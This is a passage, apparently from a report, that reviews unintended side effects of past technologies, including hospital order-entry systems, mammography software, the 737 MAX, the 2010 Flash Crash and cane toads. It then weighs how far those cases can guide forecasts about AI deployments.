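*Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) describes a study of a computer system for ordering drugs at a teaching hospital in Philadelphia. The researchers watched doctors and nurses at work, interviewed them, and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely. For example, the screen listed the sizes in which the pharmacy stocked a drug, and some doctors mistook these for recommended doses. One patient's drugs could be spread over 20 screens, so a doctor could start a new prescription without noticing an existing one.

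Chin (2005) reported objections to the study in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*. The software dated from the late 1960s, and the hospital had since replaced it. Bates pointed out that the researchers had not measured whether errors rose or fell overall. Koppel accepted that newer systems had fixed many of the old faults, but said they had introduced new ones. The study is useful as a list of things to check, but not for deciding whether to go back to paper.

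Shulman, Singer and colleagues (2005), in *Medication errors*, counted errors before and after a London intensive-care unit moved from handwritten to computerized prescribing. A pharmacist found mistakes in 69 of 1,036 handwritten prescriptions (6.7%) and 117 of 2,429 computerized ones (4.8%). Missing doses and units became much rarer. But all three errors that could have killed or permanently harmed a patient, had staff not caught them, were made on the computer. In one, a doctor using a drop-down menu ordered 7 milligrams of diamorphine, a strong opioid, *per kilogram* of body weight instead of 7 milligrams in total.

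Three cases are weak evidence that computers cause more serious mistakes. About 70% of the prescriptions in the study were typed, so even if serious errors were equally likely on paper, all three would be in typed prescriptions about a third of the time. The change in the types of error is more convincing, because picking the wrong line from a menu can't happen on paper.

Other hospitals saw a similar pattern. *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry System* reports that errors in giving drugs on an orthopaedic ward fell from 17.1% of doses to 14.1%. Patients received fewer drugs that nobody had ordered, but the share of doses given at the wrong time rose from 0.7% to 2.0%. Redwood, Rajakumar and colleagues (2011), in *Does the implementation of an electronic prescribing system create unintended medication errors*, reviewed 485 incident reports at an English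 hospital and judged that 73 of the incidents (15%) could not have happened without the computer. In about half of those, the record lacked the electronic signature showing that a nurse had given a drug, and some patients got a second dose as a result. Incident reports don't include the errors that the system prevented, so the 15% doesn't show whether errors rose or fell overall.

Mistakes are only one kind of side effect. In *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry*, Campbell, Sittig and colleagues (2006) sorted more than 300 examples of side effects into nine categories. Extra work for doctors and nurses was the most common, and new kinds of error were the seventh most common. Another category was the belief that typing an order is the same as telling the nurse about it.

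The same research group then surveyed 176 hospitals for *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Ash, Sittig and colleagues, 2007). They found that 88% rated changes in workflow as at least moderately important, compared with 47% for new kinds of error. Hospitals that had used order entry for many years gave much the same ratings as new users, which suggests that these problems don't simply go away with time. But the researchers usually relied on one person's opinion at each hospital, and that person may not have heard about every mistake on the wards.

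Electronic records in general had side effects of this kind. Colicchio and colleagues cite studies in which doctors spent up to two hours on documentation for every hour with patients. Many doctors copied old notes into new ones, which made the notes longer and the important facts harder to find. Three suppliers came to hold two-thirds of the hospital market. AI note-takers are partly a remedy for the typing these records created.

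### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first program for *computer-aided detection* in mammography in 1998. A radiologist reads the images, then displays the program's marks and looks at those places again.

The early results looked good. In 2001 Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey reported on 12,860 women at an American clinic, where radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and 49 after looking at the computer's marks. But this design could hardly have shown whether the computer made radiologists miss more cancers, because the second look could only add to the first count, and a radiologist who expects the computer's help may read less carefully the first time.

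Congress required Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, to pay extra for mammograms read with such a program. By 2008, radiologists used one for about 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a much larger study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It covered 222,135 women at 43 clinics, seven of which had introduced detection programs. At those seven, the number of cancers found barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared (the specificity) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means 3,000 more false alarms for every 100,000 such women. Biopsies rose by about 20%.

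The marks may have helped so little because so few of them pointed to a cancer. Suppose, roughly, that a program puts two marks on a typical mammogram and that five women in 1,000 have cancer. A radiologist who reads 1,000 mammograms then has to consider 2,000 marks, of which perhaps ten point to a cancer. The radiologist can easily dismiss a correct mark along with the wrong ones or, to be safe, call back too many women.

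In a 2015 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with a program and 129,807 that they had read without one. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the program and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. The study answered most of the objections that defenders of the programs could raise to the earlier findings: that seven clinics were too few, that their radiologists were still learning, and that the software was an early version for film. It did not assign the programs at random, so it could have missed a small benefit. Americans were spending more than $400 million a year on the programs at the time.

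Detection software did not improve accuracy at American clinics, most of which have one person read each mammogram, but it might have saved a good deal of work in Britain, where two people normally read each one. In a 2008 trial with about 31,000 women, Fiona Gilbert and colleagues found that one reader with a detection program caught 198 of 227 cancers, while two readers without it caught 199. The single reader called back slightly more women who did not have cancer.

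### What the newer AI systems do differently

The older programs looked for features that engineers had described in advance, such as clusters of bright specks. Current AI systems learn from very large collections of mammograms. The Swedish trial mentioned earlier was a large randomised test of one such system, which raised cancer detection and cut the reading workload.

The Swedish clinics also used AI to give each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

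A higher detection rate does not prove a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which are found between screenings after a clear result. In early 2026 they reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI might have prevented some of these cancers or made no difference, but it is unlikely to have increased them much. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

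This is far better evidence than anyone had for the older programs when Medicare began to pay for them, and the failures of 2007 and 2015 are no reason to reject it. But results in an American clinic could differ, because AI there would usually support a single reader, as the old programs did, and the clinic might buy a different product. The trial also has not shown whether fewer women die, and finding out would take many more years.

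### Adoption before evidence about patients

A 2009 law paid American hospitals to adopt electronic records. The Stanford study, the first to link order entry to a fall in deaths across a whole hospital, came out more than a year later. In 2010 Longhurst complained that the payments encouraged hospitals to install order entry "faster, rather than properly". There were too few experienced people to help every hospital at once, and few hospitals could plan for 18 months as Stanford had.

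The published research probably made the systems look safer than they were. Colicchio and colleagues note that a later review of health software found mostly positive results, and they attribute the lack of negative ones to *publication bias*, the tendency of disappointing studies to stay unpublished. In *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality"*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) praised the Pittsburgh doctors for their courage and called such setbacks "all too common". If many hospitals had such setbacks but few reported them, a forecaster who counted published failures would have underestimated the risk.

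The Pittsburgh hospital could have noticed the rise in deaths quickly. About three transferred children died in a typical month before the change, and about seven afterwards. If the deaths came evenly, there would have been 14 after two months instead of the usual six. A count that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But a hospital that tracks many figures will also get false alarms. If it tracked 32 indicators like Stanford's, and each had a 1% chance of looking alarming by luck in a given month, the board would see a false alarm about every three months.

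A clinic that bought a mammography program could not find out for itself whether the program helped radiologists find more cancers. Among 10,000 mammograms a year there are about 50 cancers, so if the program raised the share that radiologists found from 80% to 84%, they would find two more. Nobody could distinguish that increase from normal variation between years. Measuring it requires a trial or a registry that pools hundreds of thousands of mammograms, and Congress could have made Medicare's extra payment depend on one.

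## What aviation, finance and biology show about introducing new agents and systems

A clinic that bought a mammography program could not tell from its own results whether the program helped. Airlines and stock exchanges have better records, because investigators write up crashes from around the world and exchanges log every trade. Biologists have less numerical data, but they have followed some introduced species for most of a century. People in all three fields have badly misjudged something new, but those in aviation and biology have become better at predicting harm.

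### The long fall in airline deaths

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found that a passenger's risk of dying each time they board a plane fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News. The decline was steady enough to forecast without knowing why it was happening. The risk was 1 in 750,000 in 1978–1987, and assuming it would keep halving every ten years gives about 1 in 10 million for 2018–2022, which is roughly right. Barnett suggests that collision-avoidance systems, training and the work of safety agencies all contributed, but the study did not measure their separate effects.

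Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives some evidence of how technology affects safety by comparing generations of airliner. The third generation, from 1980, had electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings. The fourth, from 1988, added flight computers that stop the pilot from exceeding safe limits. Over the ten years to 2025, the third generation had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights and the fourth had 0.04. Each technology also seems to have reduced the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. Crashes where the crew flew a working plane into the ground were 87% rarer in the third generation than in the second, and losses of control were 91% rarer in the fourth than in the third.

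Airbus has an interest in this comparison because its planes made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It classifies the Boeing 737 MAX as third-generation, so that model's two crashes count toward the older generation's accident rate. It also leaves out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet determined the cause. Fourth-generation planes make 21 million flights a year. At 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, they would have less than one fatal accident a year, so reclassifying or leaving out one or two crashes noticeably changes the comparison.

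### Electronic cockpits in light aircraft

Makers of small private planes adopted electronic displays about twenty years after the airlines, and by 2006 more than 90% of new piston-engined planes had them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tested whether these "glass cockpits" made flying safer. According to AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010), the NTSB followed 8,364 single-engined planes built between 2002 and 2006, of which 5,516 had electronic displays and 2,848 had conventional dials. By the end of 2008 they had been in 266 accidents, 62 of them fatal.

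The planes with electronic displays had proportionately fewer accidents than those with dials, but their accidents were about twice as likely to be fatal. The magazine Aviation Safety puts their fatal accident rate at 1.03 per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 0.43 for planes with dials. These rates cover only 2006 and 2007, and the NTSB warned that they are based on small numbers.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) attributes much of the pattern to how people used the planes. Flying schools used more of the planes with dials, for short flights with many landings, and people often survive accidents at landing speed. The planes with electronic displays made longer trips and spent more time in cloud, where accidents are more likely to kill. But their pilots were more experienced, which should have helped. The NTSB concluded that the displays had brought no significant improvement in safety.

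The study can't show why the planes with electronic displays made harder trips. Pilots who already planned such trips may have bought those planes, in which case the displays did not cause the difference. Or the displays may have encouraged pilots to attempt trips they would otherwise have cancelled, which would be a side effect of the technology. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to compare the trips the same pilots made before and after they changed planes.

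In a 2012 study of more than 20,000 planes, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association reported that the type of plane and how people flew it mattered much more to safety than the display. However, Flying's *Glass Cockpits Provide No Safety Benefit, Study Says* reports that newer planes with electronic displays had more accidents during take-offs and landings. Long trips in bad weather do not easily explain this.

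Collisions with terrain made up 16% of accidents in the planes with electronic displays and 8% in the others. A forecaster who relied on the airlines' experience would have expected electronic displays to reduce such crashes. But airliners had a dedicated terrain warning system as well as the displays, and their pilots had to qualify on each type of aircraft, while a private pilot could switch to electronic displays without any test on how they worked.

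The displays could also fail in unfamiliar ways. In 2007, a plane flying over New Mexico had a blocked pitot tube, the intake used to measure airspeed. With dials, the pilot would have lost only the airspeed reading. On this plane, a single computer processed several readings, so the pilot also lost the altitude and rate-of-climb readings, and the display did not show why.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

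Boeing identified the hazard that led to two crashes of its 737 MAX, but misjudged how dangerous it was. The new model's larger engines tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. A false reading from one sensor was enough to activate it.

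According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem at once, correct it with their normal controls and, if it continued, switch off the motor that moved the tail. Boeing had pilots try this in a simulator that reproduced the tail movement MCAS would cause.

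In the simulator, nothing else was wrong. On a real flight, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Three crews faced this combination, and each responded differently:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew switched off the motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They landed safely.
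- On the same plane's next flight, another crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew apparently switched off the motor while the nose was still trimmed down, then switched it back on shortly before the crash. All 157 people died.

The assumption about pilots has a large effect on the estimated risk. Suppose a sensor gives this false reading once in a million flights. If every crew recovers, it causes no crashes, but if half fail to, it causes one crash per two million flights. For comparison, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counts one fatal accident from all causes per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025.

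Boeing's assumptions followed guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, and Boeing used them for all its models. The FAA and the industry had already warned in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely a design was to lead pilots into error. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop such a method, and to make manufacturers consider every warning that a fault could set off.

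Investigators had the first plane's flight data within days. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change describing the symptoms and instructing pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. The change still relied on pilots to diagnose the fault and respond correctly, and the second crash came four months later. Regulators then grounded the model worldwide.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

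On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated jointly, and the official account, the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, came out in September.

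Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote its description of events:

1. At 2:32 p.m., with the market already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a bet on the value of 500 large American companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.
2. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
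3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the pressure to the stock market.
4. By 2:45:28 the outstanding offers to buy E-minis covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

Each program was sensible by itself. A large seller normally avoids flooding the market by limiting its sales to a share of trading volume. A high-frequency trader limits its losses by quickly selling what it has just bought. But when these traders sell contracts to one another, trading volume rises without any new long-term buyers. Suppose 30,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the fund's program sells 2,700 in the next. If high-frequency traders pass the same contracts around and volume doubles to 60,000, the program sells 5,400, just when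 fewer people want to buy.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to study the traders who normally buy contracts and quickly resell them. Together these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts over the four days studied, far fewer than the 75,000 the fund wanted to sell. The high-frequency traders' behaviour did not change during the crash, so a regulator who had watched only them would have seen nothing unusual.

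#### What circuit breakers changed

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that pauses trading after a sharp price move. At 2:45:28 the exchange's system stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. E-mini prices steadied and began to recover. Five seconds is too short for most people to react, but it was long enough for other programs to place buy orders. The pause also interrupted the cycle in which trading produced more trading.

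Many individual shares, which the pause did not cover, kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Regulators introduced pauses for individual shares that June, and in 2013 added limits that prevent trades too far from the recent price.

The new rules had their own side effects. On 24 August 2015 they triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses. A fund that holds many companies' shares is hard to value when trading in some of those shares has stopped, so some funds traded well below the value of their holdings. A CFA Institute review of the evidence on funds concludes that the reforms should reduce such disruptions, but that another crash is still possible.

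#### What remains disputed

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said of the flash crash in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". Varma (2010) complained in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* that the report offered few convincing explanations.

One difficulty is that the fund sold only about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling. If that was 9% of the trading, other sellers sold about ten times as many. But much of their selling was probably traders reselling contracts they had just bought, whereas the fund was permanently reducing its holdings. The 35,000 contracts it sold were still about six times the most the short-term traders ever held.

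Researchers also disagree about how the fund sold. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the data company Nanex believes the fund's program only offered contracts at a set price and waited for buyers, which would put less direct pressure on prices. Menkveld and Yueshen found in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* that half of the program's orders waited for buyers this way and the other half accepted whatever price was available.

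Menkveld and Yueshen offer another explanation. Traders normally keep a share's price the same on every exchange by buying where it is cheaper and selling where it is more expensive. If they stop, each seller can reach only the buyers on one exchange. Menkveld and Yueshen report in INSEAD Knowledge that prices on different exchanges had diverged just before the crash, and that the shares affected first also crashed first. They call their evidence suggestive, and the traders may have stopped because they expected trouble.

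In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. But he had done the same on many other days without a crash, so his orders can't have been enough to cause one.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could have predicted the crash. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara reported that a measure of one-sided trading was abnormally high in the hours before it. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied in 2014 that the measure peaked only after the crash and mostly reflected trading volume. With complete records of a single afternoon, researchers could test dozens of possible warning signs and find some that fit by chance. They need to test those signs on other crashes, but other crashes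 have started differently. In 2013, for example, prices fell after hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House.

### The cane toad

In 1935 Queensland's sugar research bureau imported about 100 cane toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young. The toads were supposed to eat beetles whose grubs destroy the roots of sugar cane. The evidence that this would work came mainly from Puerto Rico, where a researcher had found beetles in toads' stomachs and the number of grubs had fallen after toads arrived. But those years were also unusually wet, which may have reduced the grubs instead.

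In Queensland, however, the adult beetles stayed mostly out of the toads' reach, the grubs lived underground, and young cane fields gave toads little shelter. The toads did not control the beetles and have since spread across more than a million square kilometres of Australia.

Walter Froggatt, a retired government entomologist, had warned that the cane toad could become as great a pest as the rabbit, because it ate almost anything, had no enemies and bred all year. The federal government briefly banned further releases, but lifted the ban under pressure from Queensland. Froggatt was right that the toad would become a pest, but most of the harm came from its poison rather than the traits he had warned about. Australian predators that had never met a toad ate them and died. In some places populations of large lizards fell by more than 80%, and the northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial, disappeared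 from many areas.

Rick Shine concluded in a 2010 review that no native species had died out because of cane toads, that many birds and rodents tolerate the poison, and that some of the affected predators recovered within a few decades as they learned or evolved to avoid toads. A forecast based on the first ten years in a newly invaded area would have overestimated the lasting damage to the predators that recovered.

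### How biologists test insects that eat weeds

Nine years before the toads, Australia released a South American moth, *Cactoblastis*, to control prickly pear, a cactus that had covered about 24 million hectares. Before the release, scientists offered the moth's caterpillars a range of crops to check that they would not eat them. Within about seven years, the moth had destroyed most of the cactus.

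Those early tests protected only plants that people grew for money. In 1974 the Australian scientist Tony Wapshere set out a more systematic method, which biologists still use as a basis for testing. It relies on the fact that plant-eating insects usually attack related plants, which have similar chemistry:

1. Biologists list the weed's closest relatives in the country where they want to release the insect, then more distant ones, along with important crops.
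2. They shut the insect in a cage with one plant at a time. If the larvae die, the plant is probably safe.
3. If the larvae survive, they let the insect choose between that plant and the weed, or test it outdoors in its native country.
4. Regulators decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The cage test is deliberately strict. A starving insect may eat a plant it would ignore outdoors, so the test can reject safe insects.

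In 2000 Robert Pemberton checked how well relatedness to the target weed had predicted damage to native plants, using 117 species introduced to control weeds in Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Caribbean. Fifteen of the species fed on 41 native plants. Of those plants, 36 belonged to the same genus as the target weed and four to closely related genera. Only one of the 117 species attacked an unrelated native plant. This pattern allows a regulator to estimate the risk of a new insect from a list of the weed's relatives.

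The method also explains why the same insect can be safe in one country and harmful in another. Australia has no native cacti for the moth *Cactoblastis* to eat. After people released the moth on Caribbean islands, it spread by 1989 to Florida, where it now attacks native prickly pears.

In 2014, Max Suckling and René Sforza reviewed 512 species released worldwide to control weeds and found that more than 99% had no known significant harmful effect on other plants. The true figure may be lower because nobody checks every native plant for damage, though Suckling and Sforza argue that people would probably have noticed major declines.

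One of the worst exceptions was a weevil that Canada and the United States released against thistles in the late 1960s. It damaged native thistles, which tests had shown it could develop on. Officials had accepted that risk because they placed little value on those plants.

Feeding tests can't detect indirect effects. Biologists released two species of fly in North America to control knapweed, and the flies attacked only knapweed, as predicted. But they failed to control the weed, so their larvae remained plentiful in its seed heads, where deer mice ate them through the winter. In 2006 Dean Pearson and Ragan Callaway reported that mice that tested positive for hantavirus, which can kill people, were more than three times as abundant where this food was available, though they did not show that more people fell ill.

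### Why most warnings are false alarms

Countries also screen plants that people want to import for gardens or farms. In Australia, assessors answer 49 questions about each plant, such as how it spreads its seeds and whether it is a weed elsewhere, and add up a score. In 1999 Paul Pheloung and colleagues tested this system on 370 plants whose behaviour in Australia was already known. It rejected all the serious weeds or marked them for further study, and rejected only 7% of the harmless plants. A 2008 comparison by Doria Gordon and colleagues found similar accuracy in several other regions, where the system correctly identified about 90% of major invaders and 70% of harmless plants. Part of this accuracy comes from the question about weeds elsewhere, which doesn't help with a plant that nobody has moved to a new region before.

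These error rates seem low, but most rejections can still be mistakes if harmful plants are rare. Suppose a screen catches 85% of harmful introductions and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 proposed introductions, 20 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| Total | 164 | 836 | 1,000 |

The chance that a flagged introduction is harmful is 17 ÷ 164, or about 10%. If the same screen were tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless plants, 85% of its flags would be right. The difference comes from the *base rate*, the proportion of harmful cases before screening.

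A warning that is wrong nine times out of ten can still be worth acting on. A country that acts on every flag gives up 147 harmless introductions to avoid 17 harmful ones. That is worthwhile if one harmful introduction does more than about 8.6 times (147 ÷ 17) as much harm as a harmless one does good. In 1999 Craig Smith, Mark Lonsdale and Joanne Fortune made a similar calculation for weeds and advised ignoring the screen unless this ratio was above about eight.

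Now count each harmless introduction as a gain of 1 and compare three policies:

| Cost of one harmful introduction | Admit everything | Admit only what the screen clears | Admit nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +880 | +818 | 0 |
| 100 | −1,020 | +533 | 0 |
| 300 | −5,020 | −67 | 0 |

When a harmful plant does little damage, the screen excludes too many useful plants. If the damage is 100 times the benefit of a harmless plant, screening is clearly the best policy. At 300 times, the damage from the three harmful plants that the screen misses outweighs the benefit of the 833 harmless ones it admits, so the country would do better to admit nothing until it had a more accurate test.

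Letting in an invasive plant is often costly because people can rarely get rid of it. In 2007 Reuben Keller, David Lodge and David Finnoff estimated the costs and benefits of Australia's system for screening plants over periods of ten years or more, and found that it paid for itself under all the assumptions they considered reasonable. They disagree with Smith and colleagues mainly about how much damage a weed does and for how long, rather than about how accurate the screening is.

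A flagged plant can be given a second test instead of being banned outright. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 14 of the 17 harmful plants and 22 of the 147 harmless ones that the first test flagged. About 40% of the plants still flagged will then be harmful, but two or three more harmful plants will get through. If both tests rely on whether the plant is a weed elsewhere, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second will add less.

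### What made prediction better

The three fields differ in how much they can learn from each new case:

| | Airlines | Electronic trading | Insects released against weeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past cases | About 39 million flights a year | Vast numbers of trades, but few crashes | More than 500 species |
| Tests before release | Simulators and test flights | Mostly of one firm's programs at a time | Feeding tests on the weed's relatives |
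| Investigation of failures | Required by international treaty | Regulators can demand trading records | Depends on whether anyone studies the damage |
| Time until harm appears | Usually during the flight | Minutes | Years or decades |

Fast feedback doesn't seem to be enough to make side effects predictable. Traders see the results of a crash within minutes, but researchers still disagree about what caused the one in 2010. Biologists waited decades for their results, yet they learned to predict which plants an insect would attack. An insect's diet changes slowly, so a test from 1974 is still informative, but trading firms rewrite their programs, so a warning sign from one crash may be useless in the next.

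Testing before release helped when the test included the factors that determined the outcome. Biologists can test whether an insect meant to control a weed will directly damage related plants by feeding it those plants. Boeing's simulator included the movement of the tail but not the warnings that would confuse the crew. Testing a single trading program would also have missed the Flash Crash, which came from how the programs responded to one another.

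Compulsory investigation has probably been aviation's greatest advantage, because every airline can learn from one airline's crash. But IATA found that countries had completed only 63% of the accident reports required for 2019 to 2023, with rates ranging from 81% in Russia and its neighbours to 19% in Africa. Biologists have no equivalent duty to look for damage after releasing an organism.

In finance, regulators have had more success with limiting damage than with predicting it. They can use a circuit breaker without knowing whether a large sale, a false news report or something else will start the next fall. This approach suits trading because an exchange can reopen after five minutes and cancel trades, as exchanges did with many of the most extreme ones in 2010. It is less suited to introduced species such as the toads, which nobody can recall after their release.

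## How far past cases can guide forecasts about AI

A forecaster can learn about AI from cane toads, trading programs and order-entry systems only if AI resembles them in the ways that mattered. Warnings based on such cases usually rely on an *argument from analogy*:

1. Earlier technologies had serious unanticipated effects in complex sectors.
2. Those effects arose from certain features, such as tight coupling or payments that rewarded overuse.
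3. AI deployments share those features.
4. AI deployments will therefore probably have similar effects.

Hardly anyone would dispute that AI in hospitals will have some effects nobody foresaw, because almost any large change does. Predicting a particular effect at a particular hospital requires a much stronger argument.

### Which failures people remember

Published cases are a poor sample of what happened. Suppose 1,000 hospitals install a computer system and it fails at 50 of them. If researchers write up half of the failures but only 2% of the successes, readers will find 25 failures and 19 successes. More than half of the published cases will be failures, although the system failed at only 5% of the hospitals.

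Selection can also make past technology look better than it was. Publication bias probably did this for earlier health software, and suppliers publicise their successes. Forecasters therefore can't correct for selection just by assuming that histories of technology are too gloomy.

People are also quick to explain vivid events. During the outages of November 2026, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting* (2026) that AI appeared to be partly responsible. He had just spent almost 48 hours stuck in Newark, partly because of the air traffic failure. One of the problems he listed, at the railway company Amtrak, turned out to be a separate issue, but he thought his larger point held because he had left out other outages. A longer list of outages would not show that they share a cause.

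*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable once it has happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. Each group tended to rate the ending it was given as more likely than did people who were given no ending. The same bias can make the voltage surge six days before the Iberian blackout look like an obvious warning. To judge how good a warning it was, an engineer would have to count the similar surges that no blackout followed.

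A fairer sample is a complete list of cases, fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. Robert Pemberton's check of 117 species introduced to control weeds and the NTSB's study of 8,364 light aircraft both started from such lists, so forecasters can estimate rates from them. The histories of the Pittsburgh hospital and the 737 MAX show only that serious unanticipated effects can happen.

### Choosing the cases to compare

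Even a complete list of failures doesn't show what caused them. Suppose managers had rushed 40 of the 50 bad installations and 760 of the 950 that went well. The share is 80% in both groups, so haste doesn't help predict failure, though it would look like the cause to someone who saw only the failures.

Past cases that share a label can differ in the features that matter. Deaths rose at a Pittsburgh hospital after computerized order entry was introduced but fell at Stanford, so a comparison between an AI tool and order entry has to specify the hospital. The difference seems to have depended on whether the system slowed urgent treatment, which a hospital can check for in an AI tool.

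A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the new one to base a forecast on. An AI sepsis alarm belongs to several classes, including hospital software, medical alarms and machine-learning models. The cases in a narrow class resemble the new one more closely, but there are fewer of them. Deaths rose at one of the three children's hospitals. Even if the three were a random sample, the true share of hospitals where deaths rise could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. For the species in Pemberton's study, 15 of which fed on native plants, the same kind of interval runs from about 7% to 20%. That estimate is far more precise, but it comes from weed control, which has much less in common with a sepsis alarm.

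The choice of reference class can settle a forecast before anyone looks at the evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". A forecaster who starts from electricity will expect decades of gradual adjustment, while one who starts from invasive species will expect AI to spread irreversibly. Choosing a separate class for each mechanism is usually better. For billing, the relevant cases are earlier tools that made it easier to document more, and for common-mode failures they are earlier shared software.

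### Where AI differs from earlier technology

An order-entry system does little besides take orders, whereas one language model can draft a discharge letter, summarise a drug trial and write code for a pump controller, sometimes for staff who haven't told the IT department they are using it. Such *general-purpose use* makes forecasting harder, because a hospital can't list the uses in advance, let alone test them. Law firms and banks use the same model, which helps a little because they may find a fault before it harms a patient.

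Changes after approval make forecasting both harder and easier. A supplier can replace the model behind a hospital's tool overnight, so that earlier test results are for a version no longer in use. But the supplier can also withdraw a bad version quickly, and a hospital that records the date of every update can compare patients treated before and after each one.

HSToday's *When Models Reshape Systems* makes the stronger claim that models reorganise themselves as conditions change. In one of its examples, all of which are hypothetical, a triage model starts to favour different emergencies during a heatwave. Most models in use do not relearn while they run, so usually only the patients or sensor readings change. Engineers can test the effect of such changes by replaying records of past heatwaves.

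Opaque reasoning is a more serious obstacle. An engineer can read a rule such as "reject any order without a dose" and work out when it will fail, but nobody can do that with the billions of numbers in a large model. This makes side effects harder to predict. But a hospital can test a model in ways that it could never test a doctor. It can run the model on 10,000 old cases, change only the patients' ages and run them all again. The results will show what the model does with such cases but not why, and they won't cover kinds of case the hospital didn't think to include.

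Speed makes harm harder to forecast because people have less time to step in, and their reactions no longer limit the damage. Speed also makes AI useful for security. The World Economic Forum (2026) argues that people can't monitor utilities' growing networks fast enough and that only AI can close the gap. But using AI for security can also have side effects. Latitude Media's *Utilities are facing an AI cybersecurity paradox* describes a security tool that automatically blocks a suspicious connection. Blocking a connection is usually an inconvenience, but it is "a whole other matter" if the connection links the grid to a power station.

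Suppose a utility uses a tool that checks 10,000 connections a day and wrongly blocks one in 100,000. It makes a mistake every ten days on average. If 1% of the connections are critical, it wrongly blocks a critical one about every 1,000 days. These mistakes are unusually easy to forecast because the utility can run the tool for a year with blocking turned off and count what it would have blocked. The utility can also exempt the links to power stations.

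Evidence about AI's side effects becomes outdated as AI becomes more capable. Last year's measurements may overstate how often this year's product omits symptoms from medical notes, but staff who have come to trust the product may also check it less. Test scores are also a better guide to performance on some tasks than on others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A model's excellent score in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how well it would plan a ward's discharges. A more capable model can help identify side effects by searching a deployment plan for hazards the planners missed, but it helps much less with estimating the size of those effects.

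### What tests of a single agent miss

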